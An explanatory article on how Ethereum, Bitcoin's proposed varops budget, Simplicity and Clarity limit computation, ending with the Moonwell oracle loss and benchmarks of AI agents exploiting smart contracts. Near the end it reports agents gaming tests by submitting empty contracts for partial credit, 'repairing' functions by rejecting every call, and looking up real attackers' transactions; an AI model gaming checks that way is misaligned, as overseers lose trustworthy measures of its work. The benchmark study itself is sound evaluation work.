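Glamsterdam started on Sepolia, one of Ethereum's test networks, on 6 October 2026 and was due to start on a second, Hoodi, on 26 October. CryptoPotato's *Ethereum's Much-Awaited Glamsterdam Upgrade Finally Gets a December Test Date* reports that developers called off the Hoodi launch after ChainSecurity warned that the upgrade could change how existing contracts behave. Marius van der Wijden of the Ethereum Foundation estimated that it could affect around 15,000 contracts. Auditors and researchers had identified about 200 possible problems.

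On 19 November the developers discussed whether to keep the rules and give people time to repair their contracts, or to revise the rules so that fewer contracts would break. Coin Insider's *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Faces 2027 Delay Over Smart Contract Compatibility* gives mid-January 2027 as the earliest reasonable date for the main network upgrade under the existing rules. Waiting until January to decide would have delayed the upgrade to late February or early March, even if the rules stayed the same. Revising the rules might have delayed it to April or May, because the changes would have needed new audits, development and testing.

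Progress with repairs was another argument for keeping the rules. The Ethereum Foundation had contacted more than 50 affected companies, and the three most serious problems had solutions in place or due by mid-December. Supporters of a revision wanted to see whether different rules would cause less damage. Their case was strongest for contracts that nobody could repair, since a few more months of notice would not help those.

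A revision could not have kept every such contract working, because creating new state has to require much more gas if the block limit is to rise safely. But it might have avoided the negative gas measurements, which result from how EIP-8037 returns gas rather than how much it charges.

The developers decided on 26 November to keep EIP-8037 unchanged, according to The Block, and set Hoodi's activation for 15 December at 19:12 UTC. They set no date for the main network. CryptoPotato reports that teams have until the day Hoodi activates to fix critical problems and until 10 January to fix the rest, and that the main network is expected to follow in late January or early February.

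### Prices that can neither stay nor change safely

Whenever Ethereum's developers change the gas price of an operation, they risk breaking contracts whose authors relied on the old price. But if they leave the price alone while the state grows, an attacker may eventually use it to slow down the nodes.

One remedy Tang listed in 2019 was to mark each contract with an EVM version and apply the new SSTORE prices only to contracts published after the change. This would have worked for a discount, since old contracts would have kept the high price that protected them. It is much less suitable for an increase, because an attacker could publish contracts full of underpriced operations before the deadline and keep running them at the old prices.

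Developers can avoid the dilemma where they can make node software faster, as with the arithmetic opcodes in Glamsterdam. Faster software does little to reduce the amount of data that users ask nodes to store.

The Ethereum Foundation's *EIP-8037* notes describe an earlier version of the plan that tied the price of new state to the block gas limit, so that developers would not have to correct the price each time the limit increased. Contract authors would then have faced a new price whenever the limit changed. The final version fixes the price at 1,530 gas a byte, based on a limit of 150 million. Silva, Perez and colleagues expect the limit to reach 300 million eventually and say a later proposal can recalculate the price.

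## Designs that combine a restricted language with a cost limit

Ethereum charges gas for every opcode and has to keep correcting the amounts. Bitcoin has needed few such charges because Script lacks most of the opcodes whose running time can grow quickly with the size of their inputs. Developers who want those opcodes back need a way to limit the work they cause. The Script Restoration proposals would keep Script free of loops and give each Bitcoin transaction an allowance of work. Simplicity, a separate language that also has no loops, lets a node calculate the most work a program could require before running it.

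### The budget that Taproot scripts already have

A Taproot script has a budget of 50 plus the size in bytes of the witness, the data the spender supplies, and each signature check uses 50 of that budget. According to Wuille and colleagues, the figure of 50 comes from dividing a SegWit block's limit of 4,000,000 weight units by its limit of 80,000 signature checks.

Ordinary payments never run out, because a key and a signature add about 98 bytes to the witness and checking them uses only 50. The budget matters for scripts that check the same signature repeatedly, such as this one:

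`(key) 2DUP CHECKSIGVERIFY 2DUP CHECKSIGVERIFY CHECKSIG`

`2DUP` copies the signature and the key so that the script can check them again. `CHECKSIGVERIFY` works like `CHECKSIG` but leaves nothing on the stack. The witness contains 65 bytes for the signature, 39 for the script, 34 for the proof that the coin's owner had committed to the script, and 1 for the number of items. These 139 bytes give a budget of 189, and the three checks use 150. Another `2DUP CHECKSIGVERIFY` would raise the budget to 191 and the cost to 200, so the script would fail.

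The budget also makes blocks easier to assemble. Older scripts share one limit on signature checks for the whole block, so a miner choosing the most profitable transactions has to track both weight and signature checks. Wuille (2019), in *bip-tapscript resource limits*, proposed the budget partly to avoid this. If each transaction has enough weight for its own checks, the miner only has to track weight.

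Hashing does not count towards the budget, which is safe only while items are small. If Bitcoin simply raised the limit on items from 520 bytes to 4 megabytes, a script of about 3,000 bytes could make a node hash 4 GB by repeating `DUP SHA256 DROP` a thousand times. That is more than three times as much hashing as F2Pool's slow transaction of 2015 required.

### An allowance for other operations

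In his 2024 blog post *the great opcode restoration*, Rusty Russell suggested extending the signature budget to other operations. He understood why Nakamoto had restricted Script so quickly, but thought nobody had realised at the time how hard the restrictions would be to undo. By October 2025 he had drafted four proposals, which Bitcoin Optech described as an attempt to make Script more capable while avoiding some of the compromises in narrower proposals. BIP 347 (*OP_CAT in Tapscript*), one of the narrower proposals, would restore CAT in Taproot scripts but keep the 520-byte limit, so it needs no new budget.

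Russell and Julian Moik submitted two of the four drafts in March 2026. BIP 440, *Varops Budget For Script Runtime Constraint* (Russell and Moik, 2026), defines the allowance. BIP 441, *Restoration of disabled script (Tapleaf 0xC2)* (Russell and Moik, 2026), uses it to restore the 15 opcodes in a new version of Taproot scripts. Existing nodes accept any script whose version they have no rules for, so adding rules for a new version is a soft fork.

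The allowance, called the varops budget, is 10,000 units for each unit of a transaction's weight. A transaction with a weight of 1,000 therefore has 10 million units, which it could spend on any of these:

| Work | Cost in units | Most that 10 million units allow |
|---|---|---|
| checking a signature | 500,000 | 20 checks |
| hashing | 50 a byte | 200,000 bytes |
| adding two numbers | 9 a byte of the longer number | about 1.1 million bytes |
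| copying | 3 a byte | about 3.3 million bytes |
| comparing | 2 a byte | 5 million bytes |

(Twenty different signatures would not fit into a transaction of this weight, so the script would have to check some of them more than once.)

Opcodes that do not work on data of variable length, such as DROP, do not count against the budget, because the script's length already limits how often a node can run them. The budget is meant to limit opcodes that can require a lot of computation for one byte of script.

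CAT and DUP are the standard example. To double an item of s bytes, DUP copies it for 3s units. BIP 441 charges CAT for copying both of its inputs, which costs 6s. Starting from one byte, n doublings cost

9 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1)) = 9 × (2^n − 1) units.

Twenty doublings use 9,437,175 units and produce an item of about a megabyte. A twenty-first would bring the total to 18,874,359, more than a transaction of weight 1,000 is allowed. Even after twenty, the script has to drop the item before it ends, because the node then checks that the item left on the stack is not zero. At 2 units a byte, checking this item would exceed the remaining allowance.

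The budget limits running time well but memory poorly. A transaction that filled a whole block would have 40 billion units, enough to double a one-byte item 32 times, to 4.3 GB. BIP 441 therefore also limits each item to 4,000,000 bytes, which stops the twenty-second doubling regardless of the transaction's weight. The whole stack may hold 8,000,000 bytes, about fifteen times the current maximum.

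### Pricing multiplication and shifts

A fixed price for each opcode would not work for MUL. Multiplying two long numbers by the method taught in school means multiplying every part of one by every part of the other, so numbers ten times as long need about a hundred times the work. For two numbers of n bytes each, where n is a multiple of 8, BIP 441 charges

6n + 27n²/8 units.

Multiplying two 8-byte numbers uses 264 units, and multiplying two 1,000-byte numbers uses 3,381,000. A transaction of weight 1,000 could include two multiplications of 1,000-byte numbers but not three. Multiplying two 10,000-byte numbers once would require a weight of about 33,800.

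Russell and Moik first calculated a factor of 12 in this formula, but raised it to 27 because benchmarks showed that nodes spent more time on each step than the two had assumed, especially with small numbers. In *Script Restoration BIPs*, jmoik (2026) submitted a change in June that also rounds lengths up to whole 8-byte words when it calculates the units for arithmetic, because processors handle 8 bytes at once. Multiplying two one-byte numbers therefore counts as 222 units, almost as many as multiplying two 8-byte numbers.

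LSHIFT, the opcode behind the crash of July 2010, returns under the name UPSHIFT. Its result can be very large even when both inputs are small. For example, shifting a one-byte item by 8,000,000 bits takes only a 3-byte number for the distance but produces a result of 1,000,001 bytes. Each byte of zeros that UPSHIFT adds counts as 2 units toward the cost limit, so this shift uses about 2 million units. The node has to check the size limits before it starts the shift, because just trying to build an oversized result could cause a crash.

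These prices are accurate only if every node program does the same work. The drafts therefore describe each opcode byte by byte, which confused a reviewer, Mark Erhardt, who had expected a simple statement such as "multiply A by B". Russell, posting as rustyrussell (2026) in *BIP440*, replied that the cost model has "no invisible steps". Adding 1 to 0 takes little work when the numbers are short, but a node has much more to process if someone has written the 0 as two megabytes of zero bytes. If another node program converts numbers into a different format first, its developers have to show that the conversion doesn't take too long.

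### Tests on 14 machines

Russell and Moik aim to keep their new scripts from making the slowest possible block any slower. In *Benchmarking Bitcoin Script Evaluation for the Varops Budget (Great Script Restoration)*, Moik, writing as Julian (2025), asked other developers to help test this. His program filled a block with one short pattern of opcodes, repeated until the script reached the weight limit or ran out of units. It gave the script its first stack items for free, which made the test harder to pass. He then compared the time this script took with the time needed for 80,000 signature checks.

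At that stage the allowance was 5,200 units for each unit of weight, and hashing used 10 units a byte, so one byte of script allowed hashing of 520 bytes, today's maximum item size. After tests on more machines, Russell (2026) announced in *Submission of varops budget and tapscript leaf 0xc2 BIPS* that hashing and copying would use more units. The units for one signature check would have covered hashing 26,000 bytes at the earlier rates and now cover 10,000.

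It was hard to decide how much of the budget hashing should use, because the relative speeds of hash functions vary between computers. On Moik's machine, the hash function RIPEMD160 was by far the slowest, while Anthony Towns found it faster than SHA256 on his own. Poinsot reported that hashing 520-byte items with RIPEMD160 took longer per byte of witness than anything else he had tried in Taproot, including signature checks. He thought the original budget should have counted hashing. BIP 441 keeps the 520-byte limit on inputs to RIPEMD160 and SHA1, an older hash function, and allows longer inputs only for the opcodes based on SHA256.

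The published results cover 14 machines, from a Raspberry Pi 5 to a fast desktop, though the list names only 12 models, at least one of them tested under two operating systems. On each machine, the slowest block of new scripts took less time than the slowest block possible today. The comparison used blocks full of signature checks or repeated hashing, not Poinsot's old-style blocks, which take minutes and would have been much easier to beat.

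In August 2026, however, jmoik (2026) drafted a warning in *BIP 440/441* that an attacker could double the time by mixing old and new inputs in one transaction. This is probably because the varops budget depends on the whole transaction's weight. Suppose a transaction fills a block with an old Taproot input that performs nearly 80,000 signature checks. A small new input in the same transaction would still receive about 40 billion units, enough for nearly 80,000 more checks. The result for the 14 machines therefore does not cover mixed transactions.

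Moik considered changing the calculation but decided a note would be simpler. He closed the draft in October as outdated and promised a replacement. *Recent Issues and PRs*, a list of changes submitted to the BIPs, includes a further revision of the costs from 16 November, so the figures above may change again.

### Slow blocks that somebody wants

Towns objected to the target itself. Today a slow Taproot block contains pointless repetition, so only an attacker would make one. If useful scripts could do the same amount of work, slow blocks could become common without anyone meaning harm. He did not want Bitcoin to go from "it's possible to make slow blocks" to "it's profitable to make slow blocks". Similarly, SegWit made blocks of nearly four megabytes possible in 2017, but hardly anyone had a reason to make them until inscriptions appeared.

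Greg Sanders had a similar worry and suggested a target of around 100 milliseconds a block. Moik answered that he expected average blocks to use very little of their allowance, and pointed out that a tighter limit on new scripts would not stop an attacker, who could keep using the old ones. That is true, but it does not address Towns's concern, which was about honest users.

Russell replied that ordinary scripts from honest users would take much less time than their units suggest, because the units for each operation are set for the worst case. The count for ADD, for example, includes moving the whole result to a new place in memory, which is rarely necessary. The count for division is based on a sequence of wrong guesses that he could not fully reproduce with any numbers he tried. Even if the worst case became common, he said, a block would take about as long as 80,000 signature checks,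 or 1.9 seconds on his 2023 laptop.

Towns still found this too slow. He wanted a limit of one or two seconds on the cheap rented servers and second-hand computers that a small miner might use. By his estimate, a block full of fairly ordinary payments contains about 13,000 signature checks. New scripts held to an equivalent limit would take up to about 0.3 seconds to run on Russell's laptop.

Reducing the allowance to that level would also affect honest payments with many signatures, because each check would need about 300 units of weight instead of 50. A Taproot payment with ten keys and ten signatures weighs about 1,400 units, which would allow only four checks. Making everything except signature checks use more of the allowance would avoid this problem.

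Moik later measured a real program that uses CAT to verify proofs of computation, and posted the result in *Benchmarking Bitcoin Script Evaluation for the Varops Budget (Great Script Restoration)*. Its 72 transactions filled 88% of a block but used only 0.03% of the block's varops budget under the 2025 operation weights, and ran in about 10 milliseconds. The example only weakly supports his view of average use, because the program did not use the restored MUL or large stack items, and Moik acknowledged that versions using them could do far more computation.

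Starting with a small allowance is safer because developers can later introduce a larger one with another script version, by soft fork. Reducing an allowance that proves too large could prevent people from using transactions they have already signed, as with BIP 54.

### How the allowance differs from gas

Both systems assign a number of units to each operation, but a more efficient program saves its users money only on Ethereum. On Bitcoin, a transaction's fee and varops budget both depend on its weight. The fee for a transaction of weight 1,000 is the same whether it hashes 20 bytes or 200,000. Authors therefore have no financial reason to reduce a script's work unless it would exceed the budget, which makes Towns's worry more serious.

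A Bitcoin transaction that exceeds its allowance is invalid and pays no fee. Honest users can avoid this because a script uses only the transaction and the coins it spends, so the spender can run it beforehand to find exactly how many units it needs. Such a test is less reliable on Ethereum, where another transaction may change a contract's records between the test and the actual run.

Bitcoin nodes would still do some unpaid work checking invalid transactions. Towns calculated that the largest transaction that nodes usually pass on, a tenth of a block, might take 190 milliseconds to check, and an attacker could send invalid transactions that take just as long. But each transaction's size limits the work needed to check it, and Towns thought that checking transactions in parallel would mostly solve the problem.

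Because the allowance depends on weight, someone whose script needs more computation also has to make the transaction larger. Wuille and colleagues had foreseen this and suggested putting the extra weight in Taproot's unused annex field. The network would then have to transmit data used only to raise the computation allowance. Kaspa, another cryptocurrency, avoids this by including a computation budget in each input. In an example in Kaspa's *Script Pricing*, an input's budget allows up to 39,999 units, its script uses 41,200, and the transaction fails. A larger budget raises the fee, so users have a reason to estimate carefully.

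The varops budget keeps block assembly simple. In a reply to *Benchmarking Bitcoin Script Evaluation for the Varops Budget (GSR)* (Julian, 2025), O'Connor warned that a second limit alongside weight would make choosing transactions a very hard packing problem. He had read Moik's code as applying both the old signature budget and the new varops budget, but Moik replied that the new budget replaces the old one in the new scripts. Ethereum's developers accepted this complication when they gave blocks separate totals for execution and new state.

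### Calculating the cost before the program runs

Because varops costs depend mainly on the length of data, software can show that many scripts will stay within budget for every possible input. It can do this for every program written in Simplicity. The bitcoin++ interview *Script Restoration with Julian Moik* describes Script Restoration as a smaller change to Bitcoin's current design than Simplicity would be.

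O'Connor presented Simplicity in 2017. Since 2025 it has been in use on Liquid, a network related to Bitcoin in which a group of companies produces the blocks. A Simplicity program is a single expression built from smaller ones, and the size of every input and output is fixed in advance. This expression takes one bit and reverses it:

`comp (pair iden unit) (case (injr unit) (injl unit))`

- `iden` returns its input, and `unit` returns an empty value.
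- `pair` runs two expressions on the same input and puts their results together.
- `comp` runs one expression and passes the result to the next.
- `case` runs its first branch if the bit is 0 and its second if it is 1.
- `injr unit` returns 1, and `injl unit` returns 0.

If the input is 0, `pair` produces the 0 together with an empty value. `case` then chooses its first branch, which returns 1.

A node can calculate the cost from the inside outwards. Suppose each part costs one unit (the real prices vary). The cost of `comp` or `pair` is 1 plus the costs of both expressions inside it. For `case` it is 1 plus the cost of the more expensive branch, because only one of them runs. The `pair` here costs 3 and the `case` also costs 3, so the whole expression costs

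1 + 3 + 3 = 7 units.

The calculation for memory is similar. The node needs room for the result that `comp` passes on, plus the memory needed by whichever of its two expressions uses more, since they run one after the other and can use the same space. The result passed on here is a single bit, because the empty value takes up no room.

If one branch performs one signature check and the other performs three, the bound includes all three, even when the program takes the shorter branch. Simplicity reduces this overestimate by letting a spender replace an unused branch with its hash. The node then calculates the bound for the remaining code.

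### Short programs that run for years

The absence of loops does not keep Simplicity programs short-lived, because a program can use an expression many times after defining it once. Call the expression above N0, and define N1 as `comp N0 N0`, N2 as `comp N1 N1`, and so on up to N50. The cost doubles each time, with one more unit for `comp`:

cost of Nn = 2 × cost of N(n−1) + 1 = 8 × 2^n − 1.

N50 would need 2^53 − 1 steps, about nine quadrillion, which would take more than three months at a billion steps a second. A memory limit would not rule it out, because each level adds just one bit and its memory bound is only 51 bits.

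The same doubling made the chain of 51 Ethereum contracts expensive. But a Simplicity program, unlike a contract, cannot create new code or choose what to call while it runs. The node receives the complete program and can calculate the cost of N50 in about fifty short steps, without executing any of it.

The node still needs a limit to compare the result with. O'Connor said in his reply to Moik that Simplicity uses the same kind of budget as existing Taproot scripts, with its costs "computed statically instead of dynamically at runtime for better or for worse". The main benefit is that a node can reject a program that exceeds the budget before running it, so an attacker cannot get much free computing time. The drawback is that the spender needs a budget for the worst case, even if the program will do less.

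A Simplicity program can repeat a step only up to a fixed maximum number of times. A program that repeats a step up to 1,000 times has to provide for all 1,000, although it can define the step once and build the repetitions by doubling. It can't keep searching until it finds an answer, so the spender has to run any such search beforehand and supply the answer.

### Fast code for common tasks

Basic Simplicity expressions are too small to be practical on their own. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes many of them, and a hash or signature check takes far more. Simplicity therefore has "jets", which are fast precompiled versions of common expressions. When a program uses a jet for SHA256, the node runs ordinary machine code instead of working through the hash bit by bit. The Simplicity expression still defines the correct result, so developers can test the fast code against it or try to prove that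 the two always agree.

Jets bring back the problem of pricing. Adding up the steps of the original expression would greatly overstate the cost, so each jet needs a price based on how long its machine code takes to run. If the price is too low for some computers, an attacker can slow those computers by repeating that jet, much as the attacker of 2016 repeated EXTCODESIZE. The program's cost could still be calculated before it ran, but would be a poor guide to its running time. Jets do not search a growing database of contracts, however, so one of the main reasons that Ethereum's prices become outdated does not apply to them.

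Clarity, the contract language of the Stacks network, has no recursion or unlimited loops either, but its contracts keep records between transactions. This makes it useful for shared funds and exchanges, but it also means that nodes have to limit reading and writing as well as running time. *More Accurate Cost Functions for Clarity Native Functions*, a proposal on the Stacks forum, describes five limits for each block, on running time, the number of reads, the number of writes, and the amounts of data read and written. According to an early analysis it cites, running time was the limit that mattered for 80% of transactions. Even without unlimited loops, the Stacks developers had to correct the running times they had assumed for Clarity's functions. The proposal was to replace them with measured ones, so that more transactions would fit into a block.

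## Smart contracts written and attacked by AI

An Ethereum node can stop a contract that runs out of gas, and a node running Simplicity can reject a program that would need too much computation before it starts. Neither check tests whether the program's answer is right. On 15 February 2026, a lending service called Moonwell started using a price formula that was missing a multiplication, and the error left it with about $1.78 million in unpaid loans. Its developers had recorded Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, as a co-author of the change.

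### A $2,200 token priced at $1.12

Moonwell consists of contracts on Base and two other networks. Some users deposit tokens, and others borrow them after putting up collateral worth more than the loan. If the collateral loses too much value, anyone may repay part of the loan and take collateral worth about the same amount, plus a small bonus. Lenders call this liquidation, and bots compete to do it. Moonwell values the collateral using oracles, which are contracts that supply prices.

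One kind of collateral was cbETH, a token from the exchange Coinbase that represents ether and the rewards it has earned. One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether. With ether at roughly $1,964, the price these figures imply, the oracle should have calculated

1.12 × $1,964 = $2,200.

According to Moonwell's incident report, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, the new oracle "used only the raw cbETH/ETH exchange rate". It left out the price of ether, so it priced cbETH at $1.12.

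Suppose Alice had deposited one cbETH and borrowed $1,000. When the new oracle started, a bot could repay about $1.12 of her loan and take her token, worth $2,200. Alice kept the $1,000 she had borrowed, so she was $1,200 worse off. She still owed nearly $999, but repaying it would no longer get her token back. If she didn't repay, the lenders lost that money, and the bot's gain of about $2,199 came partly from Alice and partly from them.

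Bots took 1,096 cbETH this way. The tokens were worth about $2.4 million, but at the oracle's price the bots had to repay only about $1,230 in total.

Other users borrowed cbETH instead of seizing it. If Moonwell lent up to 80% of the collateral's value, a user could have deposited $100 of another asset and borrowed 71 cbETH, worth about $156,000, with no reason to repay the loan. Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous account of the incident, puts the unpaid loans at $1,779,044.83, including $1,033,393 in cbETH.

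The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026) gives a separate figure for the borrowers' own losses, a net $2.68 million across about 181 people, which Moonwell's team proposed to repay.

According to Rekt, the bots started in the same block as the new oracle. Moonwell's risk manager noticed the wrong price and cut the borrowing limit for cbETH to almost nothing within four minutes. Liquidations continued because correcting the oracle required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days. Such delays normally give users time to react to a harmful change, but here the delay kept the wrong price in place.

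### Who made the mistake

A regular Moonwell contributor had submitted the new code, and the record of the change included the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 4.6". Critics called the oracle "vibe-coded", meaning someone had let an AI write it without properly checking the result. Rekt concludes that the AI made the error and that people let it through.

The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weak. A co-author line covers a whole set of changes and doesn't show who wrote which part. Rekt's list of Claude's contributions includes better handling of negative prices, a way to avoid publishing the same oracle twice, the removal of an unused line and a test that the price was above zero, but not the faulty formula. Claude may have written the formula, or a person may have written it and Claude didn't flag the error.

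The approval is much better documented. Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, reviewed all four changed files and left four comments, none about the missing multiplication. Human reviewers accepted the code, and Moonwell's users cast 99.1% of their votes in favour. Protos reported that the contributor's public profile showed more than 1,000 code changes in the previous week, or about one every ten minutes, which is too fast for anyone to review code carefully.

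The tests didn't catch the error because they accepted any price above zero, including $1.12. Mikko Ohtamaa, of Trading Strategy, argued that automated tests catch this kind of error whether a person or an AI wrote the code, but that Moonwell had "no test case for price sanity". A test that failed if the oracle's price differed from the market price by more than 10% would have been enough. Ohtamaa pointed out that Claude could have written such a test too. He also had Claude inspect the change afterwards, but his prompt said that an oracle address was wrong and asked which one, so the exercise couldn't show whether Claude would have found the error without being told there was one.

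Ohtamaa's explanation fits Moonwell's history better than blaming the model does. During a market crash in October 2025, a gap between Moonwell's oracle prices and exchange prices led to $1.7 million in unpaid loans. On 4 November, the day after the Balancer theft had disturbed trading in related tokens, an oracle valued a single wrsETH token at about 1.65 million ether, or $5.8 billion. An attacker began borrowing against it within 30 seconds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*. The bad debt came to $3.7 million, but Behnke (2025), in *Explained*, put the attacker's takings at about $1 million.

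Protos and Rekt mention AI only when discussing the February loss. A rule rejecting any price below half or above double the previous one would have prevented both the November and February losses, though it might also reject a correct price in a severe crash.

One incident can't show how often AI-written contracts fail. To estimate that, researchers would have to compare losses across many contracts of similar size and purpose, some written with AI and some without. Co-author lines wouldn't reliably separate the two groups, because developers can use a model without recording it. Moonwell's largest price-feed loss, in November, was twice the size of the one involving code that listed Claude as a co-author.

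### Why neither kind of limit would have helped

The faulty formula contains no loop and uses less gas than the correct one, which also has to fetch the price of ether, usually from another contract. On Ethereum, the first access to a contract in a transaction currently uses 2,600 gas, and the multiplication uses another 5. A gas limit low enough to stop the faulty formula would also have stopped the correct one. A tool that rewrote contracts to use as little gas as possible would have chosen the faulty version unless a test showed that its answer was wrong.

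A lower gas limit would not have prevented the liquidations either. Each was an ordinary transaction, so a lower limit would only have spread them over more blocks, and the bots had days to carry them out.

A language without loops would also have accepted the faulty formula. In Simplicity, leaving out the multiplication would lower the program's calculated resource use. In Bitcoin Script, which lacks a multiplication opcode, the correct formula would be harder to write than the faulty one.

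Another language restriction could have caught the error. The ratio of 1.12 is in ether per cbETH, and the price of ether is in dollars per ether. Multiplying them gives dollars per cbETH, just as multiplying metres per second by seconds gives metres. If a language tracked these units, its compiler could reject ether per cbETH where the contract needs dollars per cbETH. The programmer would still have to label each price feed correctly, since a feed with the wrong label would pass the check.

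### Attacks on copies of old contracts

Researchers have also tested whether AI agents can attack contracts. An agent is a language model that can run commands, look at the results and try again. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, published SCONE-bench, a test made up of 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, the agent gets the source code and a private copy of the blockchain as it was at an earlier block, and has 60 minutes to write a working attack. The agent starts with a million units of the network's currency and succeeds if it ends with at least 0.1 more.

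Ten models, with eight attempts each, together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts and took a simulated $550.1 million. This total is hard to interpret because the models may have read about many of the attacks in training. Xiao and colleagues looked separately at contracts exploited after their models' training data ended. Three models together exploited 19 of these 34 contracts, for at most $4.6 million.

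Two contracts accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million. The other 17 brought in about $370,000 in total, an average of roughly $22,000 each. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both found the flaw in FPC, one of the two large contracts, but GPT-5 took $1.12 million while Opus took $3.5 million, because Opus went on to drain every pool that held the faulty token. The amount taken depends on how thoroughly an agent exploits a flaw and, even more, on how much money the contract holds. Xiao and colleagues found almost no connection between the complexity of a contract's code and the amount attackers took.

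*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reported results for Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, on 12 exploits made public since the start of that year. With eight attempts at each, the model succeeded on all 12, taking a simulated $35 million. The next-best model took about $20 million. Only Mythos Preview exploited a contract called Makina, and only one other model exploited Truebit.

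The rise from $4.6 million to $35 million doesn't measure progress, because the two tests used different contracts holding different amounts of money. It is fairer to compare models on the same 12 contracts, where the amount Anthropic's best models took had doubled about every three weeks since Opus 4.5. With only 12 contracts, though, a single large one can shift the trend considerably.

None of this money was real, and a thief would face obstacles that the test leaves out. On a private copy of the blockchain, nobody else tries to exploit the contract first, and nobody can pause it during the attack. A million ether is also far more than most attackers own. They can borrow large sums for one transaction through a flash loan, but only as much as lending contracts have available.

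### What was wrong with the contracts

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CyberChainBench*, assembled 541 past exploits from the same public collection as SCONE-bench, and sorted them by what was wrong with the code:

| Root cause | Share of exploits | An example of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting error | 32% | Balancer's inconsistent rounding |
| Price manipulation | 23% | a lender trusts a price that an attacker can distort for one transaction |
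| Access control | 18% | a stranger could claim Parity's library |
| Input validation | 17% | SafeMoon let anyone destroy other people's tokens, for a profit of $8.6 million |
| Reentrancy | 9% | The DAO's split function |

Moonwell's formula would count as an accounting error, since the contract's own arithmetic was wrong. All five types are logic errors in the broad sense that the programs ran as written but didn't do what their programmers intended. If "logic error" covers only faulty arithmetic and record-keeping, the share is 32%.

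No type covers running out of gas or overloading nodes, so the share of such cases is zero. This is partly because the collection contains only attacks that somebody could reproduce, and Huang and colleagues excluded from their tests those with no profit they could calculate. GovernMental's blocked jackpot, for example, made nobody richer, and the attacker of 2016 spent money to slow the nodes down. The zero is therefore evidence that thieves seldom need to overload anything, but not that contracts never fail in that way. Dedaub estimated that an attacker might disable about 15,000 contracts with long lists, which suggests that many could.

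A ban on reentrancy that worked perfectly and broke nothing else would have prevented 9% of these exploits. The other types are harder to forbid in a programming language, because an addition or a transfer may be right in one contract and wrong in another. Of the 541 exploits, 455 took place before 2025, and AI agents wrote far fewer contracts then.

### Finding, exploiting and repairing a flaw

Huang and colleagues gave agents three tasks. For detection, the agent receives a contract's address and must name the type of flaw and the function that contains it. For exploitation, the agent is told both and must write the attack. Its score is the share of the real attacker's profit that it takes, capped at 100%. For patching, the agent also sees the original attack and must write a replacement contract that blocks it but still lets honest users' past transactions succeed.

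The best scores the paper reports are 37.5% for detection, 43.7% for exploitation and 23.4% for patching, all by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its attacks cost an average of $2.39 each to produce. (The detailed results also contain a patching score of 24.5%, apparently for the older GPT-5.2, but give that model 17.5% elsewhere.)

The exploitation task names the flawed function, so these numbers do not show that agents exploit flaws more easily than they find them. The detection scores may also be too high. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 36.3% at detection on exploits from before 2025 and 20.9% on later ones, which were not in its training data. Its exploitation score fell less, from 44.9% to 38.8%. Training data about an old attack may help a model identify the flawed function, but the model still has to write an attack that works.

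Earlier results came from EVMbench, a test that OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm published in February 2026. It uses 120 flaws that human auditors had found in 40 projects. Help Net Security's *Open-source benchmark EVMbench tests how well AI agents handle smart contract exploits* (2026) reports that a program checks each attack by inspecting the contracts' balances afterwards. The best agent exploited 72% of the flaws it was tested on and repaired 41.5%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. Hints about the flaw's location raised success from 63% to 96% for exploits and from 39% to 94% for repairs. The researchers concluded that finding the flaw in a large codebase was the hardest part.

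a16z crypto's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, by the research team of another investment firm, points the other way. The team gave an agent running GPT-5.4 the addresses of 20 contracts and told it to look for price manipulation. The agent produced profitable attacks on 10 of them, but it had used a public website to look up the transactions of the real attackers. Once the team blocked this, the agent managed only 2 out of 20, as MPost's *When AI Agent Finds The Bug But Can’t Break The System* reports. In every failed case it had found the flaw and couldn't turn it into a profit.

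The two results are compatible. The a16z agent had already been told what kind of flaw to look for, and exploiting price manipulation often takes a long series of loans and trades, while exploiting a missing permission check may take a single call. When the team gave the agent written instructions for price manipulation attacks, its success rate rose to 70%. But the team had based the instructions on the same 20 incidents, so the agent would probably do worse on new ones.

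*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) also found that good results on flaws from audits don't guarantee good results on real incidents. In one incident, a contract was supposed to pay an exchange whenever the exchange called it, but it never checked who was calling, so anyone could collect tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 found the mistake, while GLM-5 reported several unrelated problems. On an audited project called Curves, the best of 15 set-ups exploited only one of three flaws. The agent made itself the manager, set the fees to zero and sold tokens, collecting about 1.4 ether in 11 transactions. The other two required more complicated manipulation of how the project shared out its fees.

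Repairs were difficult because they had to stop attacks without blocking honest users. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 98.9% of the attacks in CyberChainBench, but only 1.1% of its repairs also let honest users' transactions through. The easiest way to stop an attack on a function is to make the function reject every call. Agents did this while Huang and colleagues were developing the test, which is why the score also depends on replaying honest transactions. An early version of the exploitation task gave partial credit for any attack code that compiled, and agents submitted empty contracts to collect it.

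Of the 541 exploited contracts, 388 had no mechanism for replacing their code, so even a perfect repair could not have been applied to them after deployment. Their owners could only have published a new contract and asked users to move.

### Searching contracts with no known flaw

All these tests use contracts already known to be vulnerable. For that reason, Xiao and colleagues wrote that their main results could not show what an attacker would earn after paying for the search. To find out, they ran two agents on contracts with no known flaws. They started with the 9.4 million contracts published between April and October 2025 on Binance Smart Chain, another network that runs the EVM. They kept the 2,849 that were recently traded tokens with public source code and at least $1,000 available for trading.

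Both agents found two new flaws, about one per 1,425 contracts, and their simulated attacks brought in $3,694. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, leaving an average profit of $109 per flaw.

In CyberChainBench's 200 exploitation cases, GPT-5.5 took a simulated $57.4 million at a total cost of about $478. It made about $120,000 per dollar spent, compared with $1.06 for GPT-5's search. GPT-5.5 is a newer model and was told which function to attack, but much of the difference comes from testing only contracts that real attackers had already exploited.

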